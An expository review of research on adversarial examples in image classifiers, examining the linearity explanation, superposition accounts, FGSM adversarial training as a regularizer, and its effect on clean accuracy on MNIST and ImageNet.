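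Nine years later, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled version of the test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using small linear networks. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the largest total. The network compressed the input into a smaller set of numbers, then computed a score for each class from them. When there were as many of these numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts at every perturbation size tested produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. When there were fewer numbers than classes, the classes had to share directions, so raising the evidence for one class also changed the scores of others, and attacks succeeded. Accuracy under attack fell steadily as compression increased. All these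 networks were linear, so linearity cannot explain why only some were vulnerable.

Goodfellow and colleagues write in their introduction that linear behaviour in high dimensions is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples, but in their derivation they conclude only that a linear model can have them if it has enough inputs. The toy problems refute the first claim but not the second.

### What else a linear model needs

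Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples also require a decision boundary that lies close to the data. Real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and in some directions they hardly vary. A classifier's boundary can tilt along such a direction while almost every real image keeps its label. The tilted boundary runs nearly parallel to the sheet and very close to it, so a tiny step off the sheet crosses the boundary. In one of their calculations, where the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images.

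They produced this effect in a linear model. They replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise, so that no classifier could learn a rule that sorted all of them, and trained two SVMs. With regularization, the weights stayed close to the sensible solution. Without it, the SVM memorized the corrupted images, and its weights ended up about 87 degrees away from that solution. The unregularized SVM's adversarial examples looked like those of large photograph classifiers, with faint, noisy changes that a person could barely see. The changes that fool a well-regularized linear model on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7.

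From this similarity they hypothesized that adversarial examples in deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting, and that the right regularizer might remove them. They admitted that they didn't know how to regularize a deep network effectively. Their own experiments show part of the difficulty, since weight penalties prevented tilting when the SVM worked directly on pixels, but not after standard preprocessing that rescales the inputs.

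### Is linearity the cause in deep networks?

Even if some linear models are vulnerable, deep networks could be vulnerable for another reason. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether deep networks are linear over the distance that FGSM covers. Their algorithm finds every point on a straight line between two images where the network passes from one linear piece to the next. They reasoned that if the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece.

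They found that the line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, and more than a line in a random direction did. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half ranged from 0.99 to 1.76. They concluded that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that a network could be nearly linear across many pieces if the gradient hardly changed from one to the next. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece along the way. The average error was more than 250%, so the gradient at the image poorly described the gradient further along.

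This is the most direct evidence against close linearity, but it doesn't explain why FGSM works so well. The attack can work even if the gradient changes along the step, as long as it still points roughly in the step's direction and the loss keeps rising. If the slope became three and a half times as steep in exactly the same direction, the error would be 250%, but the attack would do more damage than the linear approximation predicts. An average error does not distinguish this case from one in which the gradient turns away. A better test of the explanation would compare the actual rise in loss with the rise that the gradient at x predicts.

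If the loss were linear within the perturbation budget, FGSM would already find the worst change and further steps would gain nothing. In practice, iterative attacks often do much better than FGSM. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, cite this as a weakness of the linear explanation and infer that local nonlinearity matters. Ordinary networks seem linear enough that one gradient gives a useful attack direction, though not the best one.

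A further objection is that networks have become harder to fool when made more linear, whereas the linear explanation implies the opposite. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training made the loss much less curved around each image, and therefore more nearly linear. Penalizing curvature directly, without adversarial examples, made networks about as robust as adversarial training did. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) also encourages linear behaviour during training, and reports strong robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with training five times faster than usual adversarial training. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear pieces in robust networks than in normal ones.

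On ImageNet, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured how far the loss departs from a straight line between two random points near an image. The average error for robust models was about a hundredth of the error for a normal model. Part of this gap may come from squaring the departure, since a loss surface with the same shape but one-tenth the height would also have a hundredth of the error.

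The phrase "too linear" conflates steepness with straightness. FGSM's predicted effect is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, so the damage depends on how steep the loss is. Linearity determines whether the prediction holds over the whole budget. A constant function is perfectly linear but cannot be fooled, while a steep linear function is easy to fool with one step. Adversarial training makes the loss around each image less steep and less curved. The 2014 results fit this reading. The RBF network resisted in the sense that its confidence dropped, because its output fades towards zero away from its templates. Ordinary networks lack a loss that stays flat near the data, and Goodfellow and colleagues came close to saying so when they called for models whose behaviour is more "locally stable".

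*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) still assumes that classifiers are locally linear. It justifies this with plots of a CIFAR-10 network's decisions around randomly chosen images. Each plot covers a plane that contains the gradient direction and a random one, and the boundaries look roughly straight. This is compatible with Sotoudeh and Thakur's count, because a boundary can cross hundreds of small pieces and still look straight at a larger scale.

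### Proofs for networks with random weights

The best support for the linear explanation comes from untrained networks. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with one hidden layer, random weights and a single number as output. They proved that one step along the gradient, tiny compared with the input, almost always flips the output's sign. The step is proportional to the gradient, not to the gradient's sign, so it suits an L2 limit instead of FGSM's max-norm limit.

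In the proof, the input has d entries and a length of √d. With high probability, the output is about 1 in size, the gradient has a length of about 1, and the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance. The gradient therefore barely changes over a few units, so moving the input that far along the gradient, against the output's sign, changes the output by a few units, which is enough to flip its sign. For an image with 150,528 entries, the input has a length of 388, and the necessary change is only a few units long. Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. They add that for ReLU networks a single direction would also work for every input, which agrees with the 2014 claim that the direction matters rather than the exact point.

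*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to networks with any fixed number of layers, again by showing that they are very close to linear. The length of the adversarial change, as a share of the input's length, shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. But if the number of layers grows fast enough with the size of the input, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removes most of the restrictions on the type of unit in the two-layer case, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies convolutional networks.

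These theorems prove that near-linearity is enough to make a large family of nonlinear networks vulnerable. They don't cover trained networks, and Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that training doesn't fully preserve it.

### Accounts of which directions are weak

The linear argument explains how small changes can add up, but not why a network is sensitive to one pattern of changes rather than another. Most later explanations start from that question. According to Salvatore and colleagues, Ilyas and others proposed in 2019 that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that people cannot see. On this account, an adversarial example alters a pattern that the network correctly learned from its training data. This can be true of both linear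 and nonlinear models.

Stevinson and colleagues trace the weak directions to superposition, a term from Elhage and others (2022) for packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that features overlap and interfere. They write that linearity makes gradient attacks possible but that the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive. This also gives a different account of why attacks transfer between models. In their toy networks, attacks transferred between separately trained models only 5% of the time when the features of the data were uncorrelated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 98% when all of them followed a common pattern. The 2014 account assumed that models trained on the same task would learn similar weights, but in these experiments that happened only when strong correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement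 of features.

The evidence is less clear on real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and measured how well the overlap between classes in that layer predicted an attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes. With a two-dimensional layer, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy on clean images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, one for each class, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may be the primary cause, partly because adversarial training reduced superposition in an 18-layer image classifier. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that this happens because adversarial training makes a network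 abandon non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to represent.

Salvatore and colleagues look instead at how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise, altered it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. For a standard network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about 10. A region that large passes close to every image, so a small change can move any image into it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions, and the most robust network's had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, since adversarial training could shrink the regions and improve robustness without one causing the other.

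In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues tested their classifiers on 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a model assigned any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network's error rate was 98.35%, the softmax classifier's was 59.8%, and the RBF network made no errors. The researchers attributed the result to linearity, since a linear score keeps growing as an image moves away from the training data.

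Salvatore and colleagues write that the field has reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a 2026 study of iterative attacks, still lists near-linearity as a primary factor in its background section. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the 2014 one. Ordinary networks are steep around real images and close enough to linear over short distances that a single gradient gives a damaging direction.

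That is enough for FGSM to attack a trained network with little computation. But the attack may stop working when it is used to generate training examples, because training can lower the loss on the altered images by curving the loss surface until the gradient at x is a poor guide to which changes raise the loss. This was later found to happen in some networks.

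## How does the 2014 mixed objective act as a regularizer?

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their networks on a weighted sum of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version:

αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5 in every experiment. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. Writing x′ for the altered image, the same objective can be rearranged, with no approximation, into

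L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)[L(θ, x′, y) − L(θ, x, y)]

The 2014 mixed objective equals the ordinary loss plus half of the increase in loss that the attack causes. That increase depends on the weights, so it penalizes them, as weight decay does. The two penalties differ in what they discourage and in when they stop applying.

### One training step

A training step with the mixed objective has five parts:

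1. Run the network on a batch of clean images and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient with respect to the weights and the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Use the pixel gradient to make an FGSM copy of each image.
4. Run the network on the copies with the original labels, and backpropagate to get a second weight gradient.
5. Average the two weight gradients and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

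The fourth part treats the adversarial copies as ordinary training images, although their pixels depend on the weights. Changing the weights changes the input gradient, which can change the attack. But the attack uses the sign of that gradient, and the sign function's derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. Gradient descent therefore does not account for how the weight update will change the next attack.

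Goodfellow and colleagues also tried two attacks with useful derivatives, which let training take the attacker's response into account. One rotated the image by a small angle towards the gradient, and the other added a scaled copy of the gradient. They reported a much weaker regularizing effect, without giving figures, and suggested that these adversarial examples may be easier to resist.

Adding the gradient sometimes works well. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, scaled it to a fixed L2 length and reported encouraging accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Researchers still commonly treat the altered images as fixed. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, do so when they measure the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, because differentiating through the attack would take too much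 computation.

### Logistic regression, where the penalty is exact

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst change within the budget, so the penalty has an exact formula. The label y is +1 or −1, and the model gives the label +1 a probability of σ(wᵀx + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The margin m = y(wᵀx + b) is the log odds of the correct label, so it is positive when the model is right. The loss is ζ(−m), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

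The gradient of this loss with respect to the image is a positive number times −yw, so FGSM adds −εy·sign(w). The margin of the altered image is

y(wᵀ(x − εy·sign(w)) + b) = m − ε‖w‖₁

because w multiplied by its own signs gives the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, and y² = 1. The loss on the altered image is therefore

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b))

The 2014 paper instead gives ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − wᵀx − b)), which is correct only for y = +1. For y = −1, the penalty has the wrong sign, as if the attack helped the model. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) traces the error to a missing label in the derivation. The error doesn't affect FGSM itself, which uses the label when it computes the gradient.

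For ε‖w‖₁ = 3, the table compares the rise in loss under attack with the value of an L1 weight penalty with coefficient ε.

| Margin m | Clean loss | Loss after FGSM | Rise caused by FGSM | Added by L1 weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 3 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 3 |

Weight decay adds the same amount to the loss however well the model classifies the image. Adversarial training adds almost nothing when the margin is large, but nearly the full 3 when the model is already wrong. This is because weight decay adds ‖w‖₁ directly to the loss, while adversarial training subtracts it from the margin, inside a function that flattens out for confident correct answers. By the printed formula, the attack would lower the loss on a digit with y = −1 and a margin of 2 from 0.13 to 0.007.

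### Does the penalty fade?

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the penalty to start disappearing once a model made confident enough predictions, but they warned that it would worsen the fit of a model that already fits its training data badly. Galloway and colleagues trained a classifier of 3s and 7s on FGSM images with an ε of 0.25 and found that the penalty did not disappear. At first the model fits badly, and most digits fall in the region where the loss is nearly linear. There the objective is almost the same as L1 weight decay with a coefficient of ε, so the weights shrink and the predictions lose confidence, which keeps the digits in that region.

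These accounts are compatible, because the outcome depends on the data. Doubling w and b doubles both the margin m and ‖w‖₁, so larger weights alone do not remove the penalty. Their effect depends on the ratio m/‖w‖₁, which is the image's distance from the decision boundary in the max norm. Larger weights push the loss on the altered image towards zero if this distance is greater than ε, and increase it if the distance is smaller. The classifier that Galloway and colleagues trained on FGSM images still misclassified about 29% of test digits under attack. Digits like these lie within ε of the boundary, so the penalty on them cannot fade.

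Feng and Paudice analysed the case in which some linear rule classifies every possible altered image correctly. They proved that gradient descent, run only on the altered images with any constant step size, drives the loss towards zero. The direction of the weights approaches that of the rule with the widest margin on the altered images.

Ordinary training generally finds a different rule. In one of their examples, two inputs, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), have the same label, and ε is 1/4. Ordinary training approaches weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Adversarial training approaches a weight of zero on the second number, because the attacker can reduce that number to zero in the first input. The penalty has faded by then, but it has still changed the weights the model learns.

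It can also fade very slowly. In that example, the distance between the current direction and the final one shrinks like ln ln t / ln t after t steps, and this ratio is still about 0.19 after a million steps. Feng and Paudice also proved that, for any ε and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss stays above a fixed positive value.

### From altered images to a gradient penalty

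For a deep network, FGSM's linear approximation gives a similar formula. To first order, the attack raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the input gradient. Putting this into the mixed objective gives

αL + (1 − α)(L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁) = L + (1 − α)ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, training adds 0.125 times the sum of the input gradient's absolute entries to the ordinary loss. This penalty favours networks whose loss changes little when the pixels change. Weight decay limits the input gradient only indirectly, since a network with large weights can have a small gradient, and small weights can combine to produce a large one.

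The gradient penalty also shrinks on images that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence. The input gradient of the loss is a sum over the classes, and each class's term is multiplied by the difference between its predicted probability and the correct value, 0 or 1. When the network is nearly certain and right, all these differences are close to zero. Lyu and colleagues made the same point about their method, which avoids over-regularizing by adjusting the regularization to how the model performs on each image.

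Penalties on the input gradient are older than adversarial examples. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) added a penalty that depends on the network's derivatives, to keep small changes in the input from changing the outputs. They expected this to improve accuracy on new data. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) writes the method for modern classifiers as the usual loss plus λ times the squared L2 norm of the input gradient. Double backpropagation is named for its second backward pass, which computes how the input gradient changes with the weights.

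That second pass was an obstacle for early work on adversarial examples. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), researchers who suggested a gradient penalty had trouble computing its derivative with respect to the weights and used approximations. That paper derives an exact algorithm, but *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) points out that the earlier paper's experiments used a finite difference, penalizing the change in loss between an input and its adversarial example. The mixed objective also penalizes this change, which is exactly the bracketed term in its rearranged form.

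Lyu and colleagues derived a family of penalties by limiting the size of the attack in different norms. A max-norm limit gives FGSM and a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient. An L2 limit gives an attack along the gradient and a penalty on its L2 norm. With an L1 limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute changes, the attack changes only one pixel, and the penalty depends only on the largest entry of the gradient. They considered the penalty on the L1 norm unnatural because it does not treat all directions equally, and preferred the penalty on the L2 norm.

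*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, by Simon-Gabriel and others, states that for small ε, training on half clean and half altered images, as in the 2014 objective, amounts to a gradient penalty with a weight of ε/2.

### Why random noise is a weaker penalty

Training on randomly altered images also works as a penalty on derivatives. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out its form for small noise. The noise has an average of zero, so its first-order effect on the loss cancels out, and the remaining effect is proportional to the variance of the noise. For a network trained on squared error, he showed that the noise has the same effect as adding

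(variance of the noise) × ½ × (sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs)

An adversarial change lines up with the gradient, so its first-order effect on the loss does not average out as that of random noise does. Halving ε therefore halves the adversarial penalty but cuts the noise penalty to a quarter.

In the logistic example, FGSM can raise the loss far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the model has 784 weights of equal magnitude, ε‖w‖₁ is 3, and the noise adds or subtracts ε at random at each pixel. The noise then makes the margin vary with a standard deviation of 3/√784, or about 0.11. For a digit with a margin of 2, the noise raises the average loss by about 0.0006, while FGSM raises the loss by 1.19, about 2,000 times as much.

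### Where the approximation breaks

The first-order formula is accurate for small changes, and ε = 0.25 is not small. Even in logistic regression, where the score is exactly linear, the loss curves upward, so the formula underestimates how much the loss rises. In the example with ε‖w‖₁ = 3, the predicted rise at a margin of 2 is 0.36 and the true rise is 1.19. At a margin of 8, the predicted rise is 0.001 and the true rise is 0.006. With an ε one-tenth as large, the true rise at a margin of 2 is only 14% greater than the prediction.

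Simon-Gabriel and his co-authors tested the match by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some with a gradient penalty and others on adversarial examples, and varying the strength of each. When they plotted gradient size, vulnerability and accuracy against the strength, the curves for the two methods nearly coincided. Seven-step PGD training gave similar curves. But they measured vulnerability with attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, a fiftieth of the change allowed on MNIST, and they warned that higher-order terms may dominate for larger changes.

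*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* compared two vision transformers on ImageNet, one trained on clean images with an L1 gradient penalty and the other on three-step PGD examples. It measured their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The gap between the models grew with ε, from 0.4 percentage points at 1/255 to 1.2 points at 2/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255, where the penalty gave 51.6% and PGD training 56.1%. The comparison may favor the penalty at the two smaller values of ε, because the PGD model was trained at 4/255.

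The type of unit matters much more. With ReLU units in a 50-layer network, the gradient penalty reached 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 31.6% for PGD training. With GeLU units, which resemble ReLUs but have no sharp corner, the penalty reached 30.0%, compared with 32.6% for PGD training. The paper attributes the failure with ReLUs to jumps in the network's gradient, which may prevent gradient descent from working on a penalty that contains that gradient.

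Maxout networks also consist of linear pieces, so the ReLU result is a reason not to treat training with the 2014 objective as equivalent to a gradient penalty. The penalty measures only the slope of the piece that contains the clean image. An altered copy may lie many pieces away, and its loss also reflects the slopes of the pieces in between.

Whereas the gradient penalty makes the loss less steep, a more recent approach tries to make the loss straighter so that the approximation holds. *SORA* (2026) describes one such method, ELLE, which Rocamora and others proposed in 2024. ELLE picks two random points within the budget and a third point on the line between them. It then penalizes the squared gap between the loss at the third point and the value found by linear interpolation between the losses at the other two.

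### The 2014 control experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues compared their method with simpler regularizers to check that the benefit came from the adversarial examples. They expected L1 weight decay to overestimate the damage an attacker could do to a network with several outputs, because it penalizes every class's weights as if the attacker could push all the class scores in the worst direction at once. A single change to the image usually cannot do that. They argued that the overestimate is even larger for deep networks.

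Adversarial training with an ε of 0.25 worked well on the 2014 paper's maxout network, but L1 weight decay on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left the network with more than 5% error on its own training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but gave no regularization benefit. Galloway and colleagues criticized this comparison for relying on a single trial. The 2014 paper does not specify the network's architecture for this experiment, how long it trained, or whether it also trained on adversarial examples.

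The second control was random noise of the same maximum size. A maxout network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel gave an error of 86.2%, and training with noise drawn uniformly from the range −ε to ε gave 90.4%. Neither kind of noise made much difference, and the networks' average confidence in their wrong answers stayed above 97%. This agrees with the calculation above, in which random noise hardly affects the loss.

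Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the controls had failed to reproduce the regularizing effect, but they reported no test error on clean digits for any of them. The noise results show only that noise does not protect against FGSM, and the L1 figure is a training error.

In another experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers trained a maxout network until it no longer confidently labelled images of pure random noise as digits. This did not harm accuracy on real digits, but did not significantly improve it either. So correcting a network's behaviour on strange inputs does not automatically help with ordinary ones, and any accuracy gain from adversarial examples must come from something more specific.

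### Altering the hidden layers

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial training helped most when applied to hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues found the opposite with FGSM and maxout networks, and concluded that it is usually better to alter only the input.

A maxout network can cancel most of the effect of changes to its hidden layers because its hidden outputs have no upper limit. Suppose training adds a change of size ε to each output of a hidden layer. If the network multiplies the weights entering that layer by ten and divides the weights leaving it by ten, it computes the same function as before, but the added change has a tenth of its former effect. Goodfellow and colleagues observed the hidden outputs becoming very large in practice. The network cannot do this with pixels, whose scale is fixed, or with sigmoid units, which the 2013 network used and which cannot exceed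 1. In another saturating network, built on a model of neurons in the visual cortex, altering the hidden layers worked about as well as altering the input.

The researchers also tried rotating the vector of hidden outputs. The network can't cancel out this change by making its outputs larger, because the effect of a rotation grows with the length of the vector. Maxout networks trained successfully this way, but rotation regularized them much less than altering the input did.

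Goodfellow and colleagues got worse results when they altered the outputs of the final hidden layer, which made the network underfit. Only a linear classifier follows that layer, and its output cannot stay constant around every training point while still giving different points different labels. The researchers concluded that adversarial training is clearly useful only when at least one hidden layer comes after the alteration, because the later layers then have, in principle, the capacity to resist it. In the 2013 scheme, by contrast, one of the three pools trained only the output layer.

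### Weight decay reconsidered

Galloway and colleagues argued that the 2014 paper had dismissed weight decay too quickly. They returned to the paper's linear classifier of 3s and 7s. For some runs, they set the initial weights to the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7.

| Training method | Clean error | Error after FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 classifier | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 weight decay, starting from the average digits | 4% | 59% |
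| L2 weight decay, λ = 3.25, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 weight decay, λ = 3.25, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Among classifiers with the same clean error, the FGSM-trained one did best against FGSM. But much stronger L1 decay, with a λ of 32, reduced the FGSM error to 25%, and Galloway and colleagues presented this as a warning against judging a model by a single attack. They then tried an attack that sets a few pixels to full brightness where the model's weights are most extreme. This attack reduced the FGSM-trained classifier to chance accuracy. The 2014-style classifier resisted it but not FGSM, and the classifier with L2 weight decay was reasonably robust to both.

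They describe weight decay as stretching the loss and adversarial training as shifting the images. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, so the loss changes more gradually across the boundary. Adversarial training moves every image a fixed distance towards the wrong side. If the shift is too large, nearly all the images end up on the wrong side and training becomes unstable. Their classifier failed to train with an ε of 0.5.

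They also objected that a fixed ε can be larger than an image's distance from a good boundary, so some altered digits belong to the other class but keep their old label. For the linear classifier with L2 decay, the altered digits look ambiguous, with a faint 3 visible in a 7. But this objection depends on the model. MNIST digits of different classes are more than 0.5 apart in the max norm, so a change of up to 0.25 always leaves a digit closer to its original than to any digit of another class. A flexible enough network could therefore keep the correct label for any change of that size. The 2014 paper had already advised against training linear models to resist adversarial examples, because they lack the capacity.

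The evidence for weight decay is more limited for deep networks. On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues compared a large PGD-trained network with a four-layer network that used weight decay and had 0.4% as many parameters. The small network was more accurate once ε exceeded 40/255, and when they randomly swapped 26% of the pixel values, it classified 63.1% of images correctly, against 31.7% for the large network. But the small network had also trained on PGD examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. Under PGD, the small network was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate than an otherwise identical network without weight decay when ε was below 16/255, but less accurate at larger ε. This supports using weight decay together with adversarial training.

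### Four ways to describe the method

Goodfellow and colleagues interpreted adversarial training in several ways, including as minimizing the worst-case error when an adversary alters the data. This interpretation is exact for the adversarial half of the objective in logistic regression, but in a deep network FGSM may miss the worst change. Madry and others based their 2017 formulation on this interpretation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that even training with many-step attacks only approximates the worst case, and that the result depends on how strong the attack is.

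Goodfellow and colleagues added that the method minimizes an upper bound on the average loss under random noise within the budget. The maximum loss within the budget is always at least as large as the average. But FGSM evaluates the loss at only one corner of the allowed region, and if the loss curves enough, its value there can be below the average, so the bound is not guaranteed.

They also described training as a game between the model and an adversary. The adversary follows a fixed rule, and the model adjusts slightly in response to each attack but cannot account for the next one. This process need not converge smoothly. Feng and Paudice proved that, even for a linear model, the loss can rise infinitely many times on some datasets when training uses a constant step size.

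Hard-example mining, the third interpretation, explains the advantage over random noise well. Training uses a noisy version of each image that the model is likely to get wrong, whereas random versions often leave the loss about the same, and many lower it. But this mining happens within each image, and its effect on the balance between easy and hard images is mixed. In the logistic example, an image's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The attack raises this probability from 0.12 to 0.73 for the image with a margin of 2, and from 0.0003 to 0.007 for the one with a margin of 8. The gap between the two widens, but the easy image's pull grows by a larger factor. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) similarly compares the weight gradients of easy and hard examples in ordinary and adversarial logistic regression.

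The last interpretation is active learning, in which a model chooses new inputs for a person to label. Here the model chooses the inputs, but the training procedure copies each label from the nearby original image. A person could say that an altered 3 now looks like a 7, which would teach the model something about the boundary between the two digits. Copied labels instead assume that the class does not change within ε. That assumption is the only new information the method adds to the training set, and the mixed objective enforces it most strongly where the network currently violates it.

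## Did adversarial training improve accuracy on ordinary inputs?

Adversarial training improved accuracy on MNIST, though by at most a few dozen digits in 10,000. Two years later, a similar method made an ImageNet classifier slightly less accurate. Researchers have since found several ways to gain accuracy from adversarial examples, mostly by keeping the alterations small, but training for strong robustness has almost always lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs.

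### The 2014 results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues started with the original maxout network for permutation-invariant MNIST, which had 240 units per layer and already used dropout. Adding the mixed objective cut its test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer and changed the rule for stopping training.

The original early-stopping rule ended training once the error on held-out digits had gone 100 epochs, or passes over the training data, without falling. With adversarial training, that error levelled off, but the error on FGSM versions of the same digits did not. The researchers therefore used this adversarial validation error to choose the number of epochs, then retrained the network on all 60,000 digits five times with different random seeds. Four runs had an error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%.

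| Units per layer | Adversarial training | Test error | Mistakes on 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | No | 0.94% | 94 |
| 240 | Yes | 0.84% | 84 |
| 1,600 | No | 1.14% | 114 |
| 1,600 | Yes | 0.782% (average of five runs) | 78 |

The drop from 0.94% to 0.84% is a difference of ten digits, which is significant under the Yadav and Bottou rule only if the two networks disagreed on at most about 35 digits. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report repeated runs for either figure. The 36-digit gap between the two large networks is much stronger evidence, because those networks could have disagreed on at most 192 digits, and even then a gap of 24 would be significant.

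Without adversarial training, the small network was better than the large one, so few people would have chosen the large one. The final network made 16 fewer mistakes than the small network's 94, a difference that is statistically significant only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 86 digits. The final result also reflects three changes: adversarial training, a larger network and a new stopping rule. The paper has no result for the large network with the old rule, or for the small network with the new one, so the effect of the stopping rule is unknown.

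The table shows that the effect of network size depended on adversarial training. Without adversarial training, the larger network made 20 more mistakes than the smaller one, which Goodfellow and colleagues attributed to slight overfitting. With it, the larger network made about six fewer. A regularizer should have this effect because it lets a network use extra capacity that would otherwise go into memorizing the training set.

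The average error of 0.782% was the best reported result on this version of MNIST. The previous best, 0.79%, came from a deep Boltzmann machine, a type of generative model, fine-tuned with dropout. The difference is less than one test image, and Goodfellow and colleagues called the two results statistically indistinguishable.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison with several runs per method. It used a ReLU network with four hidden layers and tuned each method's settings on 10,000 held-out digits. Ordinary training gave an error of 1.11%, and adversarial training with a max-norm limit gave 0.79%, so the gain of about 30 digits also appeared in a different network. With an L2 limit, the error was 0.71%.

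They also tried adding random changes of a fixed length to the inputs and penalizing any resulting change in the network's predictions. This reached 0.84% error, which is 27 fewer misclassified digits, compared with 32 fewer for max-norm adversarial training. The five-digit difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.03 points for each method. There are no clean-error results for the 2014 noise controls to compare with these. On clean digits, most of the benefit seems to come from making the network less sensitive to small changes in general, and a smaller part from choosing the worst change.

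### A small loss on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet, using one-step adversarial examples for half of each batch. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. This drop amounts to about 400 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation images and is roughly three times the standard error of the difference. The accuracy of a deeper version fell slightly less, from 78.7% to 78.1%.

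Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regularizer on both digits and ImageNet. A regularizer narrows the gap between training and test error but usually raises training error. A network that fits its training digits almost perfectly benefits overall, because the gap shrinks by more than training error rises. State-of-the-art ImageNet models of the time still made many mistakes on their training images, so the rise in training error was likely to outweigh the smaller gap. Kurakin and colleagues recommended adversarial training when a model is overfitting or when security matters.

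The loss in accuracy also depended on how many adversarial images each batch contained and which attack produced them. With 4 adversarial images in a batch of 32, accuracy was 78.3%, against 78.2% with none. It fell to 77.6% with 16 and to 76.3% when every image was adversarial. In a comparison after 90,000 training steps, using FGSM lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, while a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the label the model gives the lowest probability lowered it by 0.5.

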